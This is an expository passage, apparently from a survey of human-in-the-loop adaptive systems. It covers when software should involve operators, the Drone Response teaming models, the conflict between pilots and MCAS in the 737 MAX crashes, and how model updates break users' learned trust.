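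For a self-adaptive system, the levels also don't specify when to involve a person. They can describe an arrangement in which software chooses a change and a person carries it out, but not whether a particular operator is likely to succeed at a given moment.

### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Cámara and colleagues try to calculate when a system should involve a person. Their example is software that collects sensor readings from wind and solar power plants. Computers called processor nodes fetch the readings and send them to a database. When a plant connects new devices and the active nodes are full, the system has to activate another node.

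The system can add a node automatically, which takes about ten seconds and adds capacity for 80 requests a second. This method can attach only new devices to the new node. A human operator can also redistribute devices that are already connected, which makes better use of all the nodes and adds capacity for 150 requests a second. Both methods add one dollar an hour to the running costs. The operator is slower, so the system sends a text message, waits 50 seconds, and falls back on the automatic method if the problem remains.

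The model of the operator has three parts, which Cámara and colleagues adapted from research on computer security. Opportunity covers the conditions that make the task possible. Here the operator has to be on site and not busy, or the system does not ask. Willingness covers passing influences such as stress. Capability covers lasting attributes such as training. For an operator who has the opportunity,

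chance of success = capability × willingness

willingness = (maximum stress − stress) / maximum stress

Stress runs from 0 to 10 and training from 0 to 1. Capability is 1 if training is above 0.8, and a third of the training level if training is below 0.4. In between, it equals the training level.

An experienced operator with training of 0.9 and a stress level of 7 has a capability of 1, a willingness of (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.3, and a 0.3 chance of success. A new colleague with training of 0.3 and no stress has a capability of 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, a willingness of 1, and a 0.1 chance of success. In the model, the experienced operator is three times as likely to succeed as the new colleague, despite the stress.

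The capability formula has abrupt steps. An unstressed operator with training of 0.39 has a 13% chance of success, and one with 0.40 has a 40% chance. Such a jump is unrealistic, and it means that a small error in assessing an operator near that threshold can change the system's decision. Cámara and colleagues present no measurements of operators to support either formula.

The term "willingness" is also broad. A stressed operator may be very willing to help but still make mistakes, and a relaxed one may ignore the message. The operator's stress stays constant throughout each simulated run, although an urgent request to rebuild part of the system within 50 seconds would probably raise it.

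### A game against the environment

To compare the two methods, Cámara and colleagues treat the situation as a turn-based game between two players. The software and the operator together form one player, which aims to maximize total utility. The other player is the environment, which is modeled as minimizing it. A model checker then calculates the highest expected utility that the first player can guarantee, whatever the environment does.

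At each moment, the utility is

U = 0.8 × (requests handled / maximum requests) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes / maximum nodes)

so performance counts four times as much as cost. The model checker adds up this value over 200 units of time. It repeats the calculation for many combinations of training and stress, which the paper calls states.

| Policy | Average utility | Compared with always automating |
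|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 | – |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 | +1.7% |
| The better of the two in each state | 118.17 | +4.8% |
| The worse of the two in each state | 109.24 | −3.1% |

The operator strategy was better in 45% of states. It was never worth using when training was below 0.4, even for an operator with no stress. With high training, it was worth using up to a stress level of 8.

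At these limits, the system still asks a highly trained operator at stress level 8, who has a 20% chance of success, but not an unstressed operator with training just under 0.4, who has a 13% chance. The threshold for asking therefore lies between 13% and 20%. It can be this low because a failed attempt only delays the switch to the automatic method. In a chemical plant, where a botched manual change could cause a leak, the system would need a much higher chance of success before asking.

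The paper reports a larger gain of 7.94%, but this figure uses the last row of the table as its baseline, so it compares the better strategy with the worse one in every state. A company that already automates everything would gain about 4.8% by sometimes asking an operator.

Even the smaller figure depends on weighting every combination of training and stress equally. A company with only well-trained operators would ask them more often and gain more, while one whose operators are constantly under severe stress would gain less.

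The adverse environment is also more limited than the description of the game suggests, because in this model it can only advance the clock. It cannot slow the network, connect more devices or call the operator away, so the results do not show how the policy would perform under those conditions. Cámara and colleagues did not test the policy with live operators, although they planned to. They also assumed that the operator's goals always match the system's, but acknowledged that people may have their own motives.

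### When an explanation is worth the delay

Once the system decides to involve a person, it must also decide how much to tell them. An explanation may help an operator make a better decision, but it takes time to read. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) treats explaining as another action that the planner can include or leave out. The paper's example is a news website facing a possible denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests until ordinary readers cannot use it.

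A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off. Let *p*₀ be the operator's chance of making the right decision without an explanation, *p*₁ the chance with one, *V* the value of a right decision and *D* the cost of the delay. An explanation is worth giving when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *D*

Suppose a surge in traffic could come from an attack or a popular story. The right response is worth $1,000, and the time an operator spends reading an explanation costs $100. An explanation that raises a new operator's chance of responding correctly from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth $200, so the system should provide it. For an experienced operator whose chance rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, it is worth $50, so the system should omit it. If a heavier attack raises the cost of the delay to $300, the system should not make either operator read an explanation before acting. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop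 Security* (2020), a project report on this kind of framework, also makes the decision depend on the operator's capability and the cost of the explanation.

Knowing *p*₁ is the hard part. *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022) notes that, in a study of web services that uses this approach, the benefit of an explanation is an assumption of the model. A planner can work out the consequences of that assumption, but only experiments with people can show whether it is true.

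An explanation can worsen the operator's judgement. Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, count this as a second possible drawback of explaining an adaptation to a human on the loop. The explanation might persuade the operator to stop a sound adaptation or accept a faulty one. In the formula, *p*₁ would then be lower than *p*₀, and the explanation would do harm even if it took no time to read.

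In a field experiment at a public employment service, an algorithm helped counsellors predict which candidates were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw which features had influenced its prediction. They made worse decisions when this explanation conflicted with their existing beliefs about a feature, probably because the conflict drew their attention away from other relevant features.

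People may also ignore explanations. Earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, the tendency to agree with an AI system even when it is wrong. Bernstein, Krishna and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with an explanation and often decide it isn't worth the effort, so overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Their experiments found situations where explanations did reduce it.

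If they are right, the managing system calculates how much the delay would harm the website, while the operator judges how much effort the explanation takes. A page of traffic statistics might cause an acceptable delay but still take too much effort, because checking it would be as much work as investigating the surge from scratch. A short note that 70% of the requests came from addresses new to the site would be easier to check.

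### Preparing a person for a task

A system can also warn people that it will soon need them, since an operator who has to switch tasks without notice may not understand the new one in time. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, model advance notice as another optional action and illustrate it with people and robots who deliver goods together. Their planner decides whether to send a notice and in what form, based on the operator's training, the state of the system and the chance that the operator will ignore the message.

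A system can ask for help too early or too late. For example, a delivery robot may need someone to open a loading door in ten minutes. If it notifies a worker immediately, the worker has time to finish other work but may forget the request. The robot may also find another route, making the notice a false alarm, and a worker who has received several false alarms has good reason to ignore the next notice. A notice sent ten seconds before the robot arrives would be more reliable, but nearly useless to someone at the other end of the building.

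Researchers have studied the same problem in automated driving, under greater time pressure, when a car returns control to its driver. According to *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), an intervention is useful if it helps the driver understand and perform the required action in the time available. The paper also warns that drivers may rate takeover information more highly even when their situation awareness is no better. Designers therefore need to test a warning by what drivers do during the handover, which is stronger evidence than a survey in which drivers say they felt well prepared.

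### Poor measurements and surveillance

All these methods depend on information about people, and some researchers would collect a lot of it. Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, propose that factory robots take account of a worker's motivation and aggression. *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* uses personality traits to decide how much explanation someone should receive, and illustrates the idea with a virtual game. Objections to collecting this information are that nobody can measure such things well and that trying to measure them amounts to surveillance.

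The first objection carries less weight when the decision is simple. In the power-plant example, the system only has to determine whether the chance of success is above a threshold of at most 20%. For a highly trained operator at stress level 3, the stress reading could be wrong by four points in either direction without changing the decision. Precision matters more for operators close to the threshold, but there the two strategies produce similar results anyway. The larger risk is that the formula is wrong, which a better stress sensor would not correct.

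In the same example, the stress reading seems to add little. A system that ignored stress and asked every available operator with training of at least 0.4 would still avoid most of the bad requests, because roughly 40% of all states have training below that level and automation is better in every one of them. A rough calculation from the published averages gives this rule a utility of about 117, compared with 118.17 for the policy that also uses stress, so continuously monitoring stress would add about 1%. The simpler rule keeps around four-fifths of the gain over always automating, and it uses training records that an employer would normally already have.

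This is a strong argument against monitoring in that setting, since monitoring could do operators considerable harm. They may find it hard to refuse a sensor their employer wants them to wear. A stress record made to schedule tasks could later affect a decision about promotion. Operators who know this have a reason to hide their stress, which would make the readings less accurate.

The system can find out whether someone can help in less intrusive ways. It can ask "Can you do this now?" and treat silence as a no. Operators can mark themselves as unavailable without giving a reason. The system can also learn from how often its requests succeed, although a detailed log of one person's failures is also a form of monitoring. If it does use bodily signals, a device worn by the operator could process them itself, send only "available" or "unavailable", and delete the rest.

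These alternatives rely on people to judge their own condition and respond. The evidence on overconfidence shows that they often judge it badly, and in some jobs they may be unable to respond. A driver who is falling asleep cannot report it, so a camera that detects closing eyes is much easier to justify than a stress sensor on an operator who can answer a text message.

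## How people and machines share plans and control

Once a system has involved a person, both watch the same situation and can change the plan. Cleland-Huang and colleagues address this in Drone Response, the rescue system from the earlier example of a drone with a flotation device. Several drones, each with its own camera and computer, search a river or a stretch of land. Emergency workers follow them on screens, answer their requests and can take over with a handheld controller. The 2022 paper on the system extends each step of the MAPE-K loop to include the human partner. A longer follow-up, *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), adds a way of handling disagreements and describes what the team has built.

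### A loop with two planners

The extended monitor step records data about the drone and its surroundings, as well as what people have asked for, how many tasks they have and how quickly they respond. People also contribute observations. An operator might tell the drones that the missing person is wearing a red shirt, which no sensor could have discovered.

In the analyse step, both partners interpret the situation. People study the drone on a screen or look up at it. A drone's state can change before someone finishes reading about it, so the screens need live views instead of snapshots. The screens also need a history that shows why the drone made earlier decisions.

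In the plan step, a person can change the mission's goals or take over a task that the drone can't do. The machine also plans changes to how it communicates, such as sending fewer alerts when an operator responds more slowly. The person, the machine or both may then carry out the plan. The knowledge component therefore has to describe the people as well as the machines.

The 2024 paper gives an example in which a drone runs into fog. It flies lower and slower so its camera can still pick out a person, and sends the operator a message explaining the change. The operator knows a storm is approaching, so they order the drone back to its original speed but leave it at the lower altitude. The final plan uses both the drone's measurement of visibility and the operator's knowledge of the storm.

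### Eight teaming factors

The extended loop is meant to provide eight teaming factors from the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). The guide comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. The table shows which steps each factor mainly changes, according to the 2022 drone paper.

| Factor | What it requires | Steps it mainly changes |
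|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and how far it has got | Monitor, analyse |
| Predictability | People can see what the machine will do next | Analyse, plan |
| Directing attention | The machine alerts people to critical problems | Monitor, analyse |
| Solution exploration | Both partners can compare possible responses | Analyse, plan |
| Adaptability | Both partners can adjust to unexpected situations | Plan, execute |
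| Directability | People can redirect the machine's activities, resources and priorities | Analyse, plan, execute |
| Calibrated trust | People can tell how far to rely on the machine in the situation at hand | Monitor, plan, execute |
| Common ground | The partners share the relevant beliefs, assumptions and intentions | All four |

The eight teaming factors summarise what researchers recommend. For *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017), the MITRE team screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them and sorted the advice into ten themes. Eight themes became the teaming factors, and the other two cover how to present information and the design process. This method can show that a recommendation is common, but not that a system with all eight factors works better than one with four.

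Some of the factors also conflict. Every extra detail that makes a drone more observable gives the operator more to read, which makes it harder to direct their attention to an emergency. McDermott and colleagues suggest concentrating on three to five themes when interviewing a system's future users.

Directability raises the question of who has final authority. McDermott and colleagues argue that people must be able to stop, redirect or override a machine because they are ultimately accountable for how the system performs. The drone papers describe the relationship as a partnership, and the later one calls for it to be more equal. These positions are compatible when the partners agree or the person has time to intervene, but they conflict when a drone needs a decision and nobody makes one.

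### Six runtime models for a rescue

Drone Response supports the factors with runtime models, six of which appear in the 2022 paper. The task view merges the possible tasks of all active drones into one diagram and marks each drone's current task with a coloured token. An operator can see, for example, that the red and orange drones are searching, the blue one has found someone and the green one is waiting to make a delivery.

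When several drones are in the air, alerts can arrive faster than anyone can read them. The alert-ranking model always displays essential alerts. Other alerts have a priority from 1 to 5, and the model displays them only while the total stays within a limit. Both the operator and the system can change these rules during a mission.

A third model explains adaptations by filling in a template with an event, an action and a reason. One explanation might be that a drone detected mist and descended eight metres because of limited visibility. These explanations are quick to read, but they depend on the drone's own data, so a false sensor reading would produce an equally plausible explanation.

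The fourth model determines when a drone asks for help. The fifth tracks which actions the operator can take and turns buttons on and off to match. For example, the operator can ask for video from a drone that is searching, but not from one that has turned off its camera to save power on the way home. This prevents some orders that would arrive too late to make sense. The sixth is supposed to detect when a person and a drone keep undoing each other's actions.

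### One uncertain sighting

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a shape in the water on a bright afternoon. The software classifies the shape as a person and gives the classification two scores. The confidence score is the probability that the classification is correct. The reliability score reflects how far the drone can depend on that probability, given the noise in the image and any mismatch between the scene and the training data. Glare might leave confidence at 0.6 but lower reliability below its threshold.

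The drone then raises an alert and requests help. If an operator is available, they watch the video and confirm or reject the sighting, and a server sends the answer to the drone. If nobody answers within the waiting period, the server notifies the drone and logs a "human failure to respond", and responsibility returns to the drone.

The published algorithm does not specify what the drone should do next. The 2024 paper gives two different answers. The drone in its example of one operator's recent activity decides to track the victim after waiting for a reply and receiving none, but the paper's decision graph for such sightings shows an unanswered request leading to no action.

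Neither answer is safe for every decision. The drone requested help because its own judgement was unreliable, and it remains unreliable if the operator doesn't reply. The operator may also be least likely to reply when the drones most need help. Glare that impairs one drone's camera could impair those of several drones, which would then all send requests to the same operator at once.

The safest default depends on the action. Staying near the shape takes some search time, and the drone can leave later. If abandoning a real swimmer is 99 times as bad as wasting that time, the drone should stay whenever the chance that the shape is a person exceeds 1%. But the drone can't take back a dropped flotation device, and it may not have detected that a rescue boat is about to arrive. A cautious design would therefore let a drone that gets no reply keep watching and repeating its request, but not make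 the drop without evidence that the way is clear. That rule would need an exception for a swimmer who is going under with no boat nearby.

A drone cannot be held accountable for a death, so "responsibility" in the algorithm can only mean control, and the wording of the log entry matters. The operator may have been dealing with three other alerts, so a fair record would include what else was on their screen and how long they had to respond.

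In the 2024 paper, Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose adjusting the waiting period to the operator's workload. Their workload score adds four points for each drone in the air and one, two or three points for each alert, depending on how critical it is. An alert's points shrink by 30% with each unit of time, so a critical alert counts for 3 points, then 2.1, then 1.47. Slow responses add more points. When the score exceeds a threshold such as 60, the drones could stop asking the operator for decisions and instead make their own and report them. This would remove a bottleneck but reduce people's influence during the busiest part of a mission. The team has not validated the score in studies with people and regards the choice of threshold as an open research problem.

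### When each side undoes the other

Coordination can fail through silence or through a "tug-of-war", in which the person and the machine keep reversing each other's actions. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone that flies close to a river to photograph the bank. Reflections from the water disturb its sensors, which triggers a safety routine that lands the drone where it is, in this case in the river. The operator orders it to climb, but when the drone resumes control, the reflections trigger the routine again.

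The team later crashed one of its own drones in a similar conflict. A pilot was manually flying an aircraft that can hover or fly like a plane when a low-battery warning appeared. The pilot switched to hovering to land immediately, but the low battery also caused the autopilot to start a return to base, which took the drone higher. The pilot overrode the autopilot but had to land from a much greater height, and the motors failed on the way down, probably because of the battery. The team believes the first landing attempt would probably have succeeded if the system had prevented the conflict.

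According to the drone papers, the machine often wins such contests because it acts faster. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

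### What happened on the 737 MAX

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed fixed rules and did not learn. It was meant to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, explains how MCAS's rules produced a cycle.

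MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. On each flight, it relied on the angle-of-attack sensor on one side of the aircraft. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels. Using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

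Boeing assumed that pilots would fully correct the stabiliser each time MCAS moved it. Pulling back on the control column normally blocked any stabiliser movement in the opposite direction, but Boeing had disabled this safeguard for MCAS, which had to be able to work against the column.

On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS and kept control of the altitude. He then handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. During the handover, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the stabiliser setting from 5.4 to 3.4 units (lower settings push the nose further down). The first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Two more rounds with the same net loss of 1.8 units would have taken the setting to zero, the end of the scale. Eventually he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds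 of force while the aircraft continued to descend.

MCAS paused for five seconds between commands, and the captain kept up with it for as long as he was flying, so speed alone does not explain this outcome. The software's advantage was that it could repeat the same command indefinitely, while the crew had to read checklists, talk to air traffic control and change places at the controls. The rules also did not account for how often the pilots had reversed the command, which might have indicated that the sensor was wrong.

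The pilots lacked observability and predictability because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. They had some directability, since two switches beside the thrust levers could cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used these switches and reached their destination. But the switches help only a crew that recognises what is moving the stabiliser. A warning that the sensors disagreed might have led engineers to the fault after that earlier flight, but a software error had restricted the warning to aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had selected this indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them.

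The conflict between the pilots' inputs and MCAS was central to the accident, but KNKT also found problems unrelated to the design of MCAS. The first officer struggled to find the right checklist, the pilots communicated poorly, and a controller gave them eight heading changes while they were trying to control the aircraft.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give human performance in the second 737 MAX crash. The official Ethiopian report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB (2023), objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB had already published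 its comments itself because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

### Three ways to break the cycle

Boeing (2019) announced changes that would end the cycle without having to detect it. MCAS would compare both sensors and act only if they agreed. It would also act only once for each high reading, and never more strongly than the pilots could counter with the control column. These changes limit what the software can do even when its estimate of the situation is wrong.

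Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for drones, in which the system responds to a cycle by reducing the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This resolves the conflict in the person's favor, but it assumes that the person is right and stays at the controls. An operator who overrides a collision warning and then turns to another drone would leave the first one with less protection.

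The 2024 paper's method, the conflict decision graph, changes the machine's estimate instead. Two thresholds sort confidence scores into "ignore", "low" and "high", and a third sorts reliability, here called certainty, into low and high. The system takes no action on a low-confidence sighting if certainty is high, but asks for help if certainty is low. If an operator rejects a sighting, the system considers the rejection and the location when it scores later sightings. The score for a floating log should eventually fall into the "ignore" range, and the drone will stop flagging it.

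This would spare the operator from rejecting the same log ten times. However, if the operator has mistaken a swimmer for a log, the same process could suppress correct sightings of the swimmer. The paper's advice on thresholds is also questionable. For life-critical searches, it suggests setting all three low so that people become more involved. But with a lower certainty threshold, fewer sightings count as uncertain, so the drone would ignore low-confidence sightings it would otherwise have shown to a person.

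Any method for detecting conflicts also has to work at two speeds. The 2024 paper estimates that a drone in a tug-of-war needs flight commands less than half a second apart, whereas requests to check a video should be at least ten seconds apart to give people time to respond. A person can set a rule in advance for resolving a conflict, but will often be too slow to settle each round.

### Team players and mixed initiative

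Similar advice is much older than these drones. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues start from how people work together and argue that teamwork rests on a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep coordination from breaking down. Their challenges include making machines predictable and directable, having them show their status and intentions, and managing everyone's attention.

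Most of the eight teaming factors have a counterpart on this list, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because McDermott and colleagues cite related work by several of the researchers behind this list as a source for common ground and predictability. The differences are more informative. Klein and colleagues include negotiation over goals, which goes further than letting a person redirect the machine. They also want machines to interpret people's signals as well as send their own, and the 2024 drone paper moves in that direction by modelling the operator's workload.

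Another of their challenges is to limit the time and effort that coordination takes, which is not listed separately among the eight factors. Every alert, explanation and request takes up someone's time. The drone team ran into this problem with software that reserves a separate air corridor for each flight. During early tests, team members wanted a message about every reservation and watched each flight closely. Once they had validated the software, they hid the messages unless someone asked for them, which made the drones less observable but left the team better off.

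*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) examines office software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. Its example, LookOut, reads an email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. It then compares the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user and opening the calendar. This comparison produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between.

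The drone's thresholds serve a similar purpose, but Horvitz derives his from the harms and benefits of each outcome, much like the calculations for deciding when to call on a person, so designers can ask why a threshold is 0.3 and not 0.5. He also advises designers to minimise the harm from wrong guesses and make the program easy to dismiss. When a user ignores LookOut's offer, the offer lapses, which is a sensible default for a calendar, but it is harder to treat silence as a refusal when a drone is over a river.

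Klein and colleagues' work is more useful for lasting collaboration, in which partners have to keep each other informed as plans change, while Horvitz's is more useful for a single decision about whether to act or ask. With either approach, designers still have to specify what happens when the person is absent, mistaken or too late.

### What the drone project has tested

By 2024, the team had flown Drone Response outdoors with several drones and users. The team had implemented the task view and the screens that change with the available actions, and had partly implemented the alert models and the conflict decision graphs. It had not implemented the tug-of-war detector or the workload score. The crash of the team's drone is evidence that such conflicts occur, but the proposed remedy had not yet prevented one.

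The formal evaluations were user studies of the interfaces in a simulator. The 2024 paper reports no experiment comparing rescue teams that use the extended loop with teams that use an ordinary one, so it can't show that the eight factors, or the models that support them, lead to faster rescues or fewer mistakes. Its conclusion that flying the system validated the paper's ideas is too broad, particularly for parts that did not yet exist.

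The paper's example of a successful partnership is a 2005 chess victory by two inexperienced players with three PCs over a less organised group of grandmasters and supercomputers. This suggests that good coordination can outweigh individual strength, but a chess position stays the same while the players think, whereas a drone and a swimmer both keep moving.

Interviews with emergency workers gave the team a more direct reason to make the drones understandable. One firefighter wanted to know how people could tell that a drone had recognised someone in the water. During a simulated mission, someone asked, "Why is it flying there?" These questions show that people need to understand what the drones are doing, but not which display would help them.

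Designers have reason to test such advice before relying on it. Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* that forty years of research have produced extensive guidance on joint work between people and machines but little large-scale impact. For the drones, Cleland-Huang and colleagues call for field experiments, because a real crash, unlike a simulated one, causes stress and can change how much autonomy people are willing to allow.

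## How people keep up with a system that changes

People who work with a machine learn where it fails, and a change to the machine can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients she used to get right.

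The doctor's rule about elderly patients is part of her mental model, the picture of the system that she uses to decide when to rely on it. According to *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people build such models from explanations and their own use of a system, and these models are often simplified. Her rule is easy to apply, and it worked until the update.

### Predicting outcomes, actions and changes

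A nurse who works with the hospital robot may be able to predict the outcome of a mission, for example that the patient will arrive on time. She may also be able to predict the robot's next action, such as slowing down when the patient tires. Predicting how the robot will change is harder. After the repair loop retrains its surrogate model, the robot may start slowing down much earlier than it did last week.

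A person who can predict one aspect of a system's behavior may not be able to predict another. The owner of the ticket shop can count on fast responses without knowing how many servers the managing system will start next. A drone operator may know that the drone is about to land but not that it will land in the river. As a teaming factor, predictability mainly concerns the system's next action, whereas Bansal and colleagues study outcomes, specifically whether the user can tell when the machine will be right.

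### When a better machine makes a worse team

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, with a compatibility score of 90%. In 100 cases, the results are as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
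|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

In eight of every 100 cases, the new version is wrong where the old one was right. These cases make up more than half of the new version's errors, and users are least likely to catch them because they have learned from experience to trust the system there. The new version is still right on 90% of the cases the old version got right, but that figure would be 85% even if the two versions' errors were unrelated.

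Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people by hiring online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every judgement earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The researchers set the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the boxes themselves.

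The game lasted 150 rounds, and an update after round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers received a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on boxes that Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates improved the team's score, while incompatible ones lowered it below that of teams with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance then settled again as workers learned the new pattern.

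Under the same payments, a worker who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts 80 of its judgements per 100 boxes and earns $3.20. If she keeps to the same rule after the update in the table, she gains $2.88 from 72 right answers and loses $1.28 on 8 wrong ones, leaving $1.60. Once she has fully learned the new pattern, she earns $3.40. If relearning takes 50 boxes, she needs another 400 to make up the lost earnings.

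Marvin's failures followed a simple rule, and the penalty for a mistake was four times the reward for a right answer. The game therefore shows how an improvement can harm a team, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces incompatible updates. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. But a classifier trained on 200 examples is weak, and some of its right answers were probably luck that a later version would not be expected to repeat.

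### Training an update to keep old successes

Ordinary training ignores which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual measure of how wrong the new version is on a case. D equals L if the old version got that case right, and zero otherwise. With λ set to 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice. Raising λ improved compatibility and at first reduced accuracy only slightly, but further increases reduced it more. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an account of the same research, recommends explaining the change to users when making the new version compatible would reduce accuracy too much.

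New errors mislead users only where the users relied on the system. The doctor who always checks young patients herself can catch new errors in those cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the penalty to each user. In one test, where the "users" were groups such as husbands and wives, the best choice of method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The gains ranged from 3.9% for some groups to 60.5% for another.

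Personal versions also make it harder for colleagues to share what they have learned. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a doctor who works at two hospitals. Each hospital's copy of the same software has learned from local patients, so the two may give different diagnoses for identical symptoms, and the doctor has to remember which one she is using.

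Protecting what a system already gets right can also slow its learning of new material. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn additional categories. Its method protects the answers the old version got right, which can leave the classifier worse at the new categories. To compensate, the method draws on a second model trained on all the categories.

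### Updates to language models

Bansal and colleagues worked with small classifiers, but the problem also occurs in language models. Researchers call an answer that changes from right to wrong a negative flip. The share of previously right answers that flip is 1 minus the compatibility score. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old one. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the gains.

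In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of several open models. These are their results for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

| Test | Gain in accuracy | Old right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 2.1 points | 29.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1 points | 2.6% |
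| MATH (harder mathematics) | 7.5 points | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.2 points | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.8 points | 13.5% |

On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the new version lost 365 right answers and gained about 430. The average hides almost all of this movement.

The 29.3% overstates what a user would notice. The old version got only about 42% of these questions right, and the flips were concentrated among its low-confidence answers, which a user would have had little reason to trust. Low confidence explained far fewer of the flips in programming, where code that looks sound can still fail a test. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not hold for today's leading models. Sheng and Lu did not test any users, so their results measure incompatibility but not the harm it does to a team.

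### Trust that lags behind

Calibrated trust, one of the eight teaming factors, is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Much of the research on it builds on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes how trust develops over time and how context and displays influence it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that too much trust can lead people to accept wrong recommendations (over-reliance), and too little can lead them to reject useful ones (under-reliance).

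An incompatible update can lead the same person to trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others. A user who keeps to her old rule after the update in the table will accept eight wrong answers and reject thirteen right ones, even though her overall level of trust may be about right.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked participants to identify the dominant colour in an image in each of 300 trials, with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell gradually from 100% to 50% for one group and rose gradually from 50% to 100% for another. Trust declined in both groups. An aid that starts out wrong half the time may make a bad impression that later success does not change.

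Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used the same two ranges and found no difference in reported trust between the groups at any stage. But participants did use the aid more as it became more reliable and less as it became less reliable. Designers who want to know whether people have adjusted to a change should therefore observe what they do as well as ask them. The participants could also compare the aid's recommendation with what they saw, which gave them an advantage over the doctor, who may wait a month to learn whether a patient comes back.

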